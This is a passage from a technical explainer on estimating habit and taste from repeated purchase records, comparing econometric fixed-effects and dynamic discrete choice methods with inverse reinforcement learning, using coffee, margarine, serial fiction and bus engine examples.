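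The share of repeat purchases is a poor guide to inertia. Households repeated unique flavours less often than cola, but the estimated inertia for unique flavours was twice as high. The standard errors are too large to be sure of this difference. The categories are also broad, so a household that always buys the same brand of cola out of habit, but would happily switch to another cola, could show strong inertia between brands and very little between categories.

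Dano and colleagues were not surprised that the price coefficient stayed at about −0.11 when they added fixed effects, since prices probably have little to do with an individual household's tastes. They averaged prices over all the stores in a household's market area, and a single household can hardly influence that average.

### When prices respond to past choices

A person's choice in a given week may depend on taste, inertia, price and chance. The moment conditions assume strict exogeneity, which means that the chance influences in any week are unrelated to prices in every week, including later ones. Prices may be related to lasting tastes, so a grocer can charge more in a neighbourhood that loves coffee. But a customer's purchase this week must not affect the price she faces next week. Dano and colleagues describe this as ruling out feedback from past outcomes to future covariates.

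The assumption is reasonable for average soft drink prices. It is more doubtful in the employment study, which controlled for marriage and having children, because someone who loses a job may put off either one.

A recommender system that learns from past purchases violates the assumption by design. Suppose the grocer's software sends a coupon for option 1 in week 3 to half of the customers who chose option 0 in week 2, and sends no other coupons. An analyst who uses only customers with equal prices in weeks 2 and 3 drops everyone with a coupon. This removes half of the customers with history B, who chose option 0 in week 2, and none of those with history A. The ratio of A to B doubles, so the estimate of γ rises by ln 2, or 0.69. In population 1, which has no inertia, the analyst would mistake this effect of the coupon rule for a moderate habit.

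Longer records do not solve the problem in general. In *Identification in a Binary Choice Panel Data Model with a Predetermined Covariate*, Bonhomme, Dano and Graham studied a covariate with two values, such as whether a customer gets a coupon, that may respond to past choices in any way. They found that in most models, including the logit, the data cannot determine the covariate's exact effect, however many periods the analyst observes.

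Their result places no restrictions on the feedback, but a grocer knows how its own software works. If the software recorded that a random half of the customers in a certain position received a coupon, the analyst could count each customer without a coupon twice to restore the correct ratio. This fails if every customer in that position gets the coupon, because there are no customers without one to count. It also fails if the software always promotes whatever the customer bought last. The promotion then always matches the past choice, so the estimate of γ combines the customer's own inertia with the effect of the recommender.

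## How does inverse reinforcement learning treat the same data?

The fixed-effects methods measure inertia without estimating tastes. IRL is meant to estimate tastes as well, by finding a reward that would explain a customer's purchases. Its most common methods use the same equations as the econometric models, but they usually assume that everyone in the data has the same reward.

### Purchases as a decision problem

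IRL describes behaviour with a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward. In the coffee example, the state s is last week's choice and the action a is this week's, and each is either 0 or 1. This week's choice then becomes next week's state. A reward with one term for taste and one for inertia is

r(s, a) = u × a + γ × s × a.

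Option 0 earns nothing. Option 1 earns the taste u, plus the inertia parameter γ if the customer also had option 1 last week.

A customer who plans ahead also considers where a choice will leave her, since buying option 1 today makes it more rewarding next week. Let V(s) be the value of entering a week in state s, and let the discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight she gives to next week compared with this one. The total value of an action is

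Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + δ × V(a).

The second term contains V(a) because the action becomes the next state. If chance also affected the next state, the formula would use the average of V over the possible states. V itself satisfies the soft Bellman equation,

V(s) = log[exp(Q(s, 0)) + exp(Q(s, 1))],

and the customer chooses by the softmax rule,

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / [exp(Q(s, 0)) + exp(Q(s, 1))].

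The ordinary Bellman equation, which describes perfect planning, sets V(s) to the larger of the two Q values. The soft version gives a slightly higher value, and the gap is widest when the two options are equally good.

Under this rule, the log-odds of option 1 are u + γ × s + δ × [V(1) − V(0)]. If a customer ignores the future, δ is zero, so her choices follow the logit model from the earlier sections and her fixed effect α equals her taste u. If she plans ahead, α also includes the difference in value between the futures that follow the two options.

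### Two routes to the same likelihood

Econometricians arrive at these equations through dynamic discrete choice (DDC) models, which infer preferences from the choices of people who plan ahead. In a DDC model, each option's reward in a given week is r(s, a) plus a random amount that the customer knows and the analyst does not. For example, the customer may have guests who prefer option 0. She always chooses the option with the highest total. If the random amounts are independent and follow the type 1 extreme value distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, the softmax formula gives the exact probability that she chooses each option.

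Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2010, starts from totals in the data. For the reward above, these are the number of times a customer bought option 1 and the number of times she bought it twice running, with later weeks counting for less. The method finds the most random rule of behaviour that reproduces the average totals of the demonstrators, the people it learns from. It measures randomness by entropy, which for two options is highest when they are equally likely. The solution is again the softmax rule with the soft Bellman equation, and u and γ are the weights on the two totals needed to reproduce them.

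Rawat and Rust show that the two methods maximise the same likelihood, the product of the softmax probabilities of all the observed choices. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to u is the demonstrators' average total of option 1 purchases minus the total that the model predicts. The slope with respect to γ is the same difference for repeat purchases. Both slopes are zero at the maximum, so the observed and predicted totals match, which is the condition that the entropy method imposes from the start. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) note in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that researchers in a third field, transport, use the same recursion to model how drivers choose one road after another.

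The two fields explain the randomness differently. In a DDC model, every purchase is the best one for that customer in that week, for reasons the analyst can't see. Maximum entropy IRL adds the entropy of behaviour to the reward, which, taken literally, means people like being unpredictable. Rawat and Rust object that it is unclear why anyone would care about this. In the DDC model, the same term more naturally represents the average benefit a customer gets from responding to her hidden circumstances. Bayesian IRL, a 2007 method, instead treats departures from the best option as mistakes.

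What an assistant should do depends on whether customers switch by mistake or for good reasons, even though the data and the fitted model are the same in both cases. In population 2 from the grocery example, customers repeat last week's choice 82 percent of the time. Suppose they like both coffees equally but have a switching cost of 1.52, in units of log-odds. An assistant that always repeated the last order would save each customer an average of 0.27 a week in switching costs. If her switches were mistakes, she would be better off by that amount. If she switched for good reasons, she would also lose the 0.47 a week she gains by responding to circumstances, so the assistant would leave her 0.20 a week worse off.

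### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

With two states and two actions, a reward function consists of four numbers. Behaviour provides only two measurements, the probabilities of choosing option 1 after each option, so many different reward functions lead to the same choices.

IRL researchers describe this ambiguity with potential-based reward shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and replace r(s, a) with

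r(s, a) + δ × h(a) − h(s).

In other words, the customer receives a bonus, discounted by a week, for arriving in a state and loses it when she leaves. Subtracting h(s) does not affect her choice because it is the same for both actions. The bonus δ × h(a) differs between actions, but she expects to lose it next week, so it cancels in Q. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) confirm in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that, for a known discount factor, every reward that produces the same softmax behaviour has this form.

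One such reward is r = log π, the logarithm of each choice's probability. The exponentials of these rewards add to 1 in every state, so V is zero everywhere and the softmax rule returns the original probabilities. This reward fits any behaviour perfectly but only restates what people did.

The table gives four rewards that all produce the behaviour of population 2 when the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose last week's choice matters because it leaves the customer's coffee machine set up for that coffee. The last column shows what each reward predicts if the customer gets a new machine that resets to option 0 every week.

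| Reward | 0 after 0 | 1 after 0 | 0 after 1 | 1 after 1 | Share choosing option 1 with new machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the probability | −0.20 | −1.71 | −1.71 | −0.20 | 18% |
| Cost of 1.52 for each switch | 0 | −1.52 | −1.52 | 0 | 18% |
| Option 0 always worth zero | 0 | −2.88 | 0 | 0.15 | 5% |
| Option 1 always worth zero | 0.15 | 0 | −2.88 | 0 | 46% |

The third row shows customers with a strong distaste for option 1 (u = −2.88) who get a bonus for repeating it. The fourth row shows the opposite, a strong taste for option 1 and a bonus for repeating option 0. The inertia parameter is 3.03 in every row because shaping cannot change it in this model, but the customers' behaviour does not determine their taste.

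Van der Laan and colleagues prove that behaviour still determines some comparisons. If the discount factor and the way actions change the state stay the same, all of these rewards give the same answer for how much better one rule of behaviour is than another from the same starting point. A customer who starts on option 0 and buys option 1 every week from then on is 1.52 worse off than if she had stayed with option 0, whichever row is correct. But the rows give different answers for whether a customer settled on option 1 is better off than one settled on option 0. The second row makes them equal, the third favours option 1 by 1.52, and the fourth favours option 0 by the same amount. The grocer needs this second comparison to know whether the woman would have been just as happy with a cheaper coffee had she started there.

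To get a unique reward, econometricians choose a normalising action and assume that they know its reward in every state, usually zero. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that this gives a unique reward, as does fixing the average reward across actions in each state. In population 2, setting that average to zero gives the second row plus a constant. These assumptions select one row, but the data can't show whether it is the right one. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong choice can make predictions about new circumstances wrong, even if the model fits past behaviour perfectly.

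Sometimes one action, such as buying no coffee, is a natural candidate for a reward of zero. Setting its reward to zero in every state means assuming that going without coffee is no worse for a habitual coffee drinker than for anyone else, which is doubtful if the habit is strong. Observing the same people in a second environment can replace some of these assumptions.

### One reward for everyone

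Standard IRL fits a single reward to all demonstrators. In both population 1 and population 2, half of all customers buy option 1 in any week, and 41 percent buy it both that week and the week before. The entropy method uses only these averages, so it fits the same reward to both populations and estimates γ at 3.03 even in population 1, which has no inertia.

The econometricians' conditional likelihood uses the same two totals but removes the influence of taste by comparing only similar records, whereas standard IRL compares all records with one another.

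Leaving last week's choice out of the state doesn't solve the problem. The reward fitted to population 1 would then contain no inertia, but also no taste, because the tastes of the two halves cancel out. The model would predict even odds for every customer every week.

Accurate predictions can hide the mistake. In population 1, the pooled model gets 82 percent of next week's choices right by predicting that everyone will repeat their last choice. A model given each customer's taste would reach 90 percent. Tran and colleagues make a similar point about travel, where lasting differences between people make each person's repeated trips resemble one another. A neural network can use this resemblance to predict better without identifying its cause.

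Some methods allow demonstrators to differ, but only in skill. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) treats each person's behaviour as a mixture of the same optimal and suboptimal behaviour, in proportions that depend on their expertise. This makes sense for robot operators with the same task. In population 1, no single behaviour is best, so such a method would have to treat the customers who like one of the coffees as less competent than the other customers.

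### Sorting people into types

The main alternative is to assume that demonstrators belong to a small number of types, each with its own reward. The analyst does not know who belongs to which type, and usually estimates this with expectation-maximisation (EM). EM starts with a guess at each type's reward, then alternates between two steps. It first calculates the probability that each demonstrator belongs to each type, given their choices. It then refits each type's reward to everyone's choices, giving more weight to the demonstrators who are more likely to belong to it.

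Suppose an analyst of population 1 observes three choices per customer and fits a model without inertia. The analyst starts by guessing that there are two equally common types of customer, who choose option 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Under this guess, a customer who bought option 1 three times has a 77 percent chance of belonging to the first type. The analyst calculates this chance for every customer, then refits the model using the chances as weights, which raises the first type's probability of choosing option 1 from 0.6 to 0.71. Repeating these two steps moves that probability towards its true value of 0.9, and the second type's towards 0.1.

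*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) traces EM-based IRL to a 2011 paper by Monica Babes and colleagues. In the same year, Christos Dimitrakakis and Constantin Rothkopf gave every demonstration its own reward but assumed all the rewards came from a shared distribution. According to *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the main limitation of the EM approach is that the analyst must fix the number of types in advance. Later methods infer that number from the data.

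Econometricians call a model with a few types a finite mixture, and one with a continuous distribution of tastes a random-effects or random-coefficients model. All these models can also estimate one person's taste by combining the estimated distribution with that person's record, and they can let inertia vary between people.

However, mixtures need assumptions that fixed effects do not, including that the analyst has the right distribution of tastes, or at least enough types. Suppose that among the customers in population 1 who like option 1, half choose it with probability 0.98 and half with probability 0.82, and that those who like option 0 vary in the same way. Even if a two-type method sorted every customer into the correct group, it would estimate γ at about 0.65, because it would attribute the remaining differences within each group to inertia. With a fixed effect for each customer,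 the estimate would be zero.

Adding more types reduces this bias but risks separating customers who have the same preferences. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Marketing* (2017) used simulated shoppers to show that noise in the data can make identical customers appear to have different preferences. An assistant that relied on such a model would mistake these chance differences for personal tastes.

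### Records that start in the middle

Mixtures also have the initial conditions problem, because people's first recorded choices depend on their tastes. A simple mixture leaves out this dependence by assuming that each type's share of the population is the same for every starting state.

Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, measured how much this matters when people choose between brands. Their model has normally distributed tastes, price sensitivity and inertia, and a household's state is the brand it last bought. They compared two common shortcuts. The first takes the starting brand from the data but treats it as unrelated to taste, which makes the estimate of inertia too high. The second assumes that households begin with no loyalty to any brand, so the model attributes the first purchase entirely to taste and price,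 and the estimate of inertia is too low.

The correction assumes that households have been shopping under stable conditions for a long time. Given a household's tastes and inertia, the method can then calculate how likely each brand is to be the unknown starting brand, and it draws one using those probabilities. The table shows the average inertia parameter under each approach. The simulations have 2,000 households and a true average of 1, and the other rows use real margarine purchases.

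| Data | Starting brand unrelated to taste | No loyalty at the start | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 5 purchases each | 4.17 | 0.43 | 1.04 |
| Simulation, 25 purchases each | 1.45 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Simulation, 100 purchases each | 1.06 | 0.96 | 1.05 |
| Denver, 429 households, 1993–95 | 3.10 | 0.67 | 1.14 |
| United States, 1,829 households, 2006–11 | 2.64 | 0.65 | 1.03 |
| Same, 713 households with 10 or more purchases | 1.41 | 0.79 | 1.06 |

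Simonov and colleagues put the bias at a factor of up to 2 to 2.5. In the two full margarine samples, the first shortcut gives about 2.6 to 2.7 times the corrected estimate, and the second gives about 60 percent of it. Longer records reduce the bias only slowly. In the simulation with five purchases, about two thirds of households never switched brand, and a household would take well over a decade to make a hundred purchases.

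The two shortcuts are still useful as a quick check. In simulations with positive inertia, the true value lay between their estimates, and when there was no inertia, both estimates were close to zero. The check failed for simulated households that preferred variety.

In the corrected estimates, having bought a brand last time multiplies the odds of buying it again by about three, far more than the largest fixed-effects estimate in the soft drink data, a factor of 1.34. The margarine study looked at brands and the soft drink study at broad categories, which may explain much of the difference. But the margarine estimates also assume that tastes are normally distributed, and any lasting differences in taste that this assumption misses could show up as inertia.

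Assuming stable conditions is reasonable for margarine brands that have been on sale for years, but not for a newly launched coffee or for customers whose grocer changed the default shortly before the records began.

### Readers of serial fiction

*Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content* (Lee, Sudhir and Wang, 2026) combines a mixture of types with a normalising action. It uses 15 months of reading and payment records from a platform that publishes fiction in episodes. At each step, readers can pay for the next episode, wait for free access, or stop.

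Their method extends adversarial IRL, which Justin Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018. Adversarial IRL trains one model to imitate the demonstrators and another to tell the imitations from the real data. The second model scores each step as

g(s, a) + δ × h(s′) − h(s),

where s′ is the next state. The idea is that g learns the reward and h absorbs the shaping terms, so that the reward still works when circumstances change. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of two legs, and with a reward learned in this way it developed a new crawling gait. But the proof that g recovers the true reward requires actions with certain outcomes and a reward that depends only on the state. A taste for one coffee over another is a reward for an action, so the proof does not cover it.

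Lee and colleagues supply the missing normalisation for readers by setting both the reward for quitting and the value of h after quitting to zero, which determines g and h. They use EM to sort readers into types. Two types, "Pay & Read" and "Wait & Read", account for most of the reading and nearly all the purchases.

econirl's *AIRL-Het*, the documentation of a software package that implements the method, lists what it requires. Each reader keeps the same type throughout, the types must behave differently enough to tell apart, and quitting must be worth zero to every type. In a test on simulated readers of two types, the software assigned 89.5 percent correctly. Its predictions about new circumstances were least reliable when the way actions change the state was altered, the kind of change for which fixing the shaping terms matters most.

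The likelihood in econirl gives each type the same share whatever state a record begins in, as the first shortcut in the margarine study does. This is harmless if every reader's record starts at the first episode, but it would be a serious problem for grocery records that begin after years of shopping.

Differences between readers of the same type could also bias the model's estimates. As less interested readers drop out, the remaining ones are increasingly people who like the story. If two types don't fully capture this, the model may overestimate how engaging later episodes are, or how much having read further makes people want to continue. One of the paper's main findings, that free access to weaker episodes can lead the same reader to buy more later, is a claim about true state dependence, so it relies on the types capturing the lasting differences between readers.

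The model has some experimental support. Rawat and Rust report that Lee and colleagues fitted it to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. This is a harder test than predicting the next choice, which even the pooled model of population 1 does well.

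## Does the fixed-effects result hold when people plan ahead?

Mixtures of types can describe people who plan ahead, but the analyst has to guess how tastes are distributed. Comparing histories A = {0|0,1,1} and B = {0|1,0,1} doesn't require that guess. In 2021, Aguirregabiria and colleagues published the first proofs that extend the comparison to planners. Before then, it covered only myopic customers, meaning those who ignore the future. The comparison works unchanged if only the last choice carries over from one week to the next. If inertia grows the longer a person stays with an option, most of the result fails.

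### How taste enters the value of the future

For a customer who plans ahead, the log-odds of option 1 are, as before,

u + γ × s + δ × [V(1) − V(0)],

where s is last week's choice and δ is her discount factor. The bracket is what she gains in later weeks from having chosen option 1 today. If she buys option 1 again next week, she will earn the inertia bonus γ, and she is more likely to buy it again if she likes it. The gain therefore depends on her taste.

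V(1) − V(0) rises nonlinearly with a customer's taste for option 1. It approaches zero for customers who would hardly ever buy it and γ for those who would nearly always buy it. With γ at 3.03 and δ at 0.9, V(1) − V(0) is 1.52 for a customer with a taste of −2.88 and 2.72 for one with a taste of −1.52.

Planning ahead looked like a serious obstacle to fixed-effects methods, which cancel a person's taste when it adds the same amount to her log-odds every week. If the value of the future depended on her taste and last week's choice together, that amount would change from week to week and would not cancel. *Dynamic demand for differentiated products with fixed-effects unobserved heterogeneity* (Aguirregabiria, 2022) describes the common wisdom among economists that, for this reason, fixed-effects methods could not handle planning. Applied researchers used mixture models with a few types instead.

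### When only the last choice carries over

In the coffee example, this week's choice becomes next week's state. If a customer chooses option 1, the future is worth δ × V(1) to her, whether she had option 0 or option 1 last week. If she chooses option 0, it is worth δ × V(0), again whatever she had last week. The difference between the two depends on her taste in a complicated way, but it is the same number every week. It can therefore join her taste in a single intercept,

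α = u + δ × [V(1) − V(0)],

and her log-odds become α + γ × s. This is the logit model for myopic customers, with a different meaning for α.

Counting the terms in each history gives the same answer. The choices in history A lead to futures worth V(0), V(1) and V(1), and those in history B lead to futures worth V(1), V(0) and V(1), so the totals are equal. The denominators also match, as they did for myopic customers. The probabilities differ only because she gains γ by repeating option 1 in history A, which makes A exp(γ) times as likely as B.

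No step uses the value of the discount factor, δ. Aguirregabiria and colleagues let δ differ between people and be related to their tastes in any way. The three customers in the table all have an inertia parameter of 3.03.

| Taste u | Discount factor δ | δ × [V(1) − V(0)] | Fixed effect α | Option 1 after option 0 | Option 1 after option 1 | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.52 | 0 | 0 | −1.52 | 18% | 82% | 20.75 |
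| −1.52 | 0.9 | 2.45 | 0.93 | 72% | 98% | 20.75 |
| −2.88 | 0.9 | 1.36 | −1.52 | 18% | 82% | 20.75 |

Planning changes people's choices a lot. Of the two customers with a taste of −1.52, the planner is four times as likely to switch to option 1, because she expects the bonus for repeating it. But the ratio of A to B is the same for everyone.

The myopic customer with a taste of −1.52 and the planner with a taste of −2.88 behave identically, so an analyst could not tell from any record of their choices which one plans ahead. The analyst can learn γ without knowing this, but would have to remove the value of the future from α to learn their tastes.

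The fixed-effects method also saves a great deal of computation. Rawat and Rust explain that DDC and IRL methods typically solve the whole decision problem again for each reward they try, which becomes very slow when there are many states. The conditional likelihood contains no V, so the analyst never has to solve the problem. But the analyst does have to list every history a person could have had. With six options, there are nearly 8,000 possible histories of five choices and more than 60 million of ten. Aguirregabiria and colleagues suggest cutting long records into shorter ones, which makes the estimates somewhat less precise.

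### Chance, prices and more options

The next state may also depend on chance. Suppose a customer's state is the option she last received, and the grocer sometimes runs out of option 1 and delivers option 0 instead. In an appendix, Aguirregabiria and colleagues show that their results still hold if the customer cannot foresee these shortages and the probability of a shortage does not depend on her current state.

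Prices are harder to handle when customers plan ahead. If customers are myopic, the analyst needs equal prices only in weeks 2 and 3, and can estimate price sensitivity from price differences in week 1. But a planner may take a discount in week 1 as a sign of further discounts, which changes the value of the future by an amount that depends on her taste. Prices must therefore be the same in week 1 too, so the analyst can no longer measure price sensitivity. Aguirregabiria solves this by splitting each price into a lasting part and a temporary promotion. A promotion that doesn't help predict later prices doesn't change the value of the future, so the analyst can measure its effect on choices.

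With more than two options, the analyst can compare people who start on a reference option 0 and then choose either 0, j, k or j, 0, k. Both groups choose j and k once, but only the first switches directly from j to k. The logarithm of the ratio of the first group's size to the second's measures how much lower the switching cost is when people move directly from j to k than when they go through option 0. If j and k are the same option, it measures the cost of taking up that option plus the cost of giving it up.

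### When inertia grows with time

Now suppose inertia builds up. A customer may become more attached to a coffee with each week she drinks it, or the grocer may offer a loyalty discount that rises with each consecutive order. Let γ(n) be the amount that n consecutive weeks on option 1 add to the reward for choosing it again. One week on option 0 resets the count to zero, and time spent on option 0 has no other effect.

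For a myopic customer, γ(n) is also the increase in her log-odds, and Aguirregabiria and colleagues prove that γ(n) can be recovered from choice histories for each n. The table shows the pairs to compare for customers who start on option 0. V(n) is now the value of entering a week after n consecutive weeks on option 1.

| n | First history | Second history | Log of the ratio, myopic | Log of the ratio, planner |
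|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0,1,1 | 1,0,1 | γ(1) | γ(1) + δ × [V(2) − V(1)] |
| 2 | 0,1,1,1 | 1,1,0,1 | γ(2) | γ(2) + δ × [V(3) − V(1)] |
| 3 | 0,1,1,1,1 | 1,1,1,0,1 | γ(3) | γ(3) + δ × [V(4) − V(1)] |

In both histories of the pair for n = 2, the customer enters two weeks with a count of 0, one with a count of 1 and one with a count of 2, so the denominators match. She also chooses option 1 three times in both. But in the first history only, she chooses it after having chosen it two weeks in a row, which earns her γ(2). γ(2) combines the ordinary switching cost with any attachment that has built up, and the data do not separate the two.

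The two histories also leave a planner with runs of different lengths, three weeks after the first and one week after the second, and how much more the longer run is worth to her depends on how much she likes option 1. Suppose γ(1) is 1, γ(n) is 2 for every longer run, and δ is 0.9. The logarithm of the ratio of A to B is then 1.22 for a customer with a taste of −3 and 1.83 for one with a taste of −1. An analyst who used this logarithm as an estimate of γ(1) would overestimate it by an amount that depends on the mix of customers.

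Comparing other pairs of histories does not reveal γ(n) either. Whenever a planner extends a run from n weeks to n + 1, she receives γ(n) and moves to a future worth δ × V(n + 1). These two terms always occur together, so any comparison that cancels the future value also cancels γ(n). Aguirregabiria and colleagues prove that, in this model, comparing histories with the same value of the sufficient statistic cannot reveal γ(n) for any n.

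That is a limit of the conditional likelihood, but perhaps not of the data. The method treats V(1), V(2) and so on as unrelated unknown numbers for each person, although the soft Bellman equation relates them to her taste, her discount factor and the γ's. In the model where the last two choices matter, Honoré and Weidner found equations for a coefficient that the conditional likelihood could not estimate. A method that used the Bellman equation might recover something here as well.

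### If the growth stops

Aguirregabiria and colleagues recover one number by assuming that inertia stops growing after m weeks. From then on, an extra week on option 1 makes no difference to the future, so V(m + 1) equals V(m).

Suppose m is 2. Among customers who start on option 0, the analyst compares those who then choose 1,0,1,1,1 with those who choose 1,1,0,1,1. The logarithm of the ratio is

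γ(2) − γ(1) + δ × [V(3) − V(2)] = γ(2) − γ(1).

In the numerical example it is correctly 1 for both customers. The comparison works because customers with one and two weeks behind them face the same future if they choose option 1 again, so any difference between their log-odds must come from the inertia they have already built up.

In general, this method reveals only the last increment, γ(m) − γ(m − 1). If γ(1) were 4 and γ(2) were 5, the answer would still be 1, although the regular buyer's inertia would be 5 instead of 2. The inertia of a customer who has ordered the same coffee for a year stopped growing long ago, so the grocer needs the whole of γ(m) to measure it. If m is 1, the last increment equals γ(m), and the method reduces to comparing A with B.

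The analyst can also learn m from the data, within limits, by comparing two histories. In the first, a person chooses option 1 for n − 1 weeks, option 0 for one week, and then option 1 for n + 1 weeks. In the second, the person chooses option 1 for n weeks before the week on option 0 and n weeks after it. The two histories are equally likely for any n above m, so m is the largest n for which their frequencies differ. With seven choices per person, the analyst can test n only up to 3, and must assume that growth does not continue beyond that.

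This requires long records even for ordinary habits. If attachment to a coffee grew for 12 weeks, the analyst would need 25 weekly choices per customer. Only customers who interrupted a run of option 1 exactly once, after 11 or 12 weeks, would be useful, and there would be few of them.

Some switching costs are easier to measure. With three or more options, comparing 0, j, k with j, 0, k still works for planners whose inertia grows, because both histories end after one week on k. It works only if the cost of switching from j to k doesn't depend on how long the person has been with j.

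Aguirregabiria applies these results to shoppers who may buy nothing in a given week. His model includes the brand a household last bought and the time since that purchase, which may matter because the product runs out or wears out. Both carry over through weeks without a purchase and reset when the household buys again. He proves that records with at least four purchases per household determine the model's parameters other than the tastes, again assuming that the effect of time eventually levels off.

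### Replacing bus engines

Aguirregabiria and colleagues tested the method on a standard DDC example, John Rust's 1987 study of how the maintenance superintendent of the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace engines. Keeping an engine becomes more expensive as it ages, and replacing it resets the age to zero. Engine age corresponds to the length of the run of weeks on option 1, except that here a long run makes stopping more likely. The fixed effects are lasting differences between buses in the cost of replacing or maintaining an engine.

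They first simulated 1,000 buses. The cost of keeping an engine rose by 1 per year until the third year and then stayed level. The cost of replacing an engine varied between buses, following a normal distribution with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2. The table shows the estimated yearly rise, averaged over 1,000 simulations, with standard deviations in brackets. The true value is 1.

| Method | Years 1–7 | Years 1–14 | Years 8–21 |
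|---|---|---|---|
| All buses alike | 0.62 (0.03) | 0.58 (0.02) | 0.54 (0.02) |
| Two types of bus | 0.98 (0.05) | 0.90 (0.03) | 0.86 (0.03) |
| Fixed effects | 1.01 (0.14) | 0.99 (0.11) | 0.99 (0.11) |

Ignoring the differences between buses lowers the estimated effect of age by almost half. As in the coffee data, this happens because buses with expensive replacements keep their engines for longer, so age appears to raise the chance of replacement less than it does. Part of the gap is only a matter of scale, however, because a logit that leaves out these differences has more unexplained variation, which shrinks all of its coefficients.

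The two-type model assumes the wrong distribution, and its bias grows when the records are longer or begin in year 8. Fixed effects remove the bias but give more variable estimates. The typical error, which combines bias and variability, was much lower for the two-type model in the first seven years (0.06 against 0.14). The two methods were about equal over 14 years, and fixed effects did better when the records began in year 8 (0.12 against 0.15).

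Comparing the two estimates also tests the two-type model, though the test is not very powerful. At the five percent level, the test rejected the model in 4 percent of the simulations for years 1–7, 31 percent for years 1–14 and 52 percent for years 8–21.

The real data set was too small for a firm conclusion. Of the 104 buses, 45 never had an engine replaced during Rust's records, so they could not contribute. The other 59 had records of six or ten years. Aguirregabiria and colleagues estimated that costs stopped rising at year three and that the last increase, from year two to year three, was 1.70, with a standard error of 1.02. This would mean that the odds of keeping an engine fall by a factor of about 5.5 between those ages, but the estimate is not significantly different from zero at the five percent level. With these records, they could test only three and four years as the point where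 costs level off.

They compared the 1.70 with estimates of 0.35 to 0.45 from models in which all buses are alike, and could not reject those models. The contrast is less striking than it looks, because those models fit best when costs keep rising until year five or six. When costs have to level off at year three, the same models give a last increment between 2.01 and 2.10, close to the fixed-effects figure. When they tried a mixture with two types of bus, it always collapsed into a single type. These data therefore show how the method works but provide little evidence about whether the buses differed.

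### Which IRL problems qualify?

Maximum entropy IRL uses the same choice rule and Bellman equation, so these results apply to it directly. An IRL method could estimate inertia from pairs of histories like A and B even if its demonstrators plan ahead, care about the future to different degrees and have any mix of tastes.

But the favourable case requires the next state to depend only on the action and chance. In the general decision problem that Rawat and Rust describe, it also depends on the present state, and most applications of IRL need this. For example, a driver's left turn may lead to a motorway at one junction and a hill at another, so the value of turning left depends on her location and on how she feels about hills. Her taste then affects her log-odds differently at each junction, so no single intercept can absorb it.

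Habits that build up and fade are a problem even without planning. Suppose each purchase of option 1 adds 1 to a stock of habit, half of the stock fades every week, and the stock raises the log-odds of choosing option 1 again. If a customer begins with no habit, her stocks at the start of the three weeks are 0, 0 and 1 in history A, and 0, 1 and 0.5 in history B. The denominators no longer match, so her taste does not cancel.

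Longer records do not solve this, because the sequence of stocks determines every choice except the last. Two different histories with the same stocks must differ in the last choice alone, so they have different numbers of 1s. The only sufficient statistic is therefore the complete history, as it is with a discount that is different every week.

A designer could replace the stock with a count of consecutive weeks that stops at some maximum. For planners, fixed effects would then identify only the effect of the count's last increment. An IRL method can still include the full stock in the state and estimate its effect, but it would need an assumption about how tastes are distributed to separate that effect from lasting differences in taste.

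## Can the learner recover a person's stable preferences?

An econometrician using a fixed-effects method compares histories A and B to remove each customer's fixed effect α and estimate the inertia parameter γ. But α includes how much the customer likes option 1, which is what a preference learner wants to know.

Aguirregabiria and Carro (2021), in *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, split the likelihood of the data into two factors. The first depends only on γ, and conditional maximum likelihood uses only this factor. The second is the probability of each customer's sufficient statistic, which in the two-option model consists of N, the number of times she chose option 1, and D, her last choice minus her starting choice. All the information about α is in the second factor, which the fixed-effects estimate of γ ignores.

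A preference learner could take γ from the econometricians and use N and D to estimate each customer's α. But many records contain little information about α, and α is not the same as taste.

### A customer who never switches

Suppose the grocer knows from other customers that γ is 2, and wants to know α for the woman who has ordered option 1 every week for a year. Her record has a starting choice and 51 repeats, so its probability is

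[exp(α + 2) / (1 + exp(α + 2))]^51.

The likelihood is 8 percent if α is 1, 40 percent if it is 2, 88 percent if it is 4 and 98 percent if it is 6. It keeps rising with α and never reaches a maximum, so the maximum likelihood estimate of α is infinite.

Her record puts α above 0.8 with 95 percent confidence, but this bound depends on γ. If γ were 4, the bound would be −1.2, and a customer with that α would choose option 1 only 23 percent of the time after a week on option 0. So if inertia is strong enough, a year of identical orders does not show whether she would usually go back to that coffee after a week on the other one.

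A Bayesian method gives a finite estimate by adding a prior, which is an assumption, made before seeing the record, about which values of α are plausible. The table gives the estimates for three priors, all bell curves centred on zero, with γ at 2. The last column shows the discount on option 0, in log-odds, that would make her as likely to choose it as option 1 if she ignores the future.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Most probable α | Option 1 after a week on option 0 | Discount needed |
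|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 82% | 3.5 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 95% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 99% | 6.9 |

The estimate depends mostly on the prior. A second year of identical orders would raise the figure in the first row only from 1.5 to 1.9. The choice of prior hardly affects the prediction for next week's order, because she will almost certainly buy option 1 again under all three priors. It matters if the assistant has to decide whether a cheaper coffee would make up for losing her usual one.

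A mixture model estimates the prior from other customers' records, which helps if those records are informative. But if they are short, they have the same weakness. A customer with an α of 5 and one with an α of 10 will both almost always choose option 1, so the records give very little evidence of how many customers there are of each kind.

A short record gives a finite estimate only if both options appear after the starting choice, and even then the estimate is crude. If three choices follow a given starting choice, N and D can take only six combinations of values, so the grocer can sort customers who share that starting choice into at most six groups, however much their tastes vary.

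### Taste and the cost of starting

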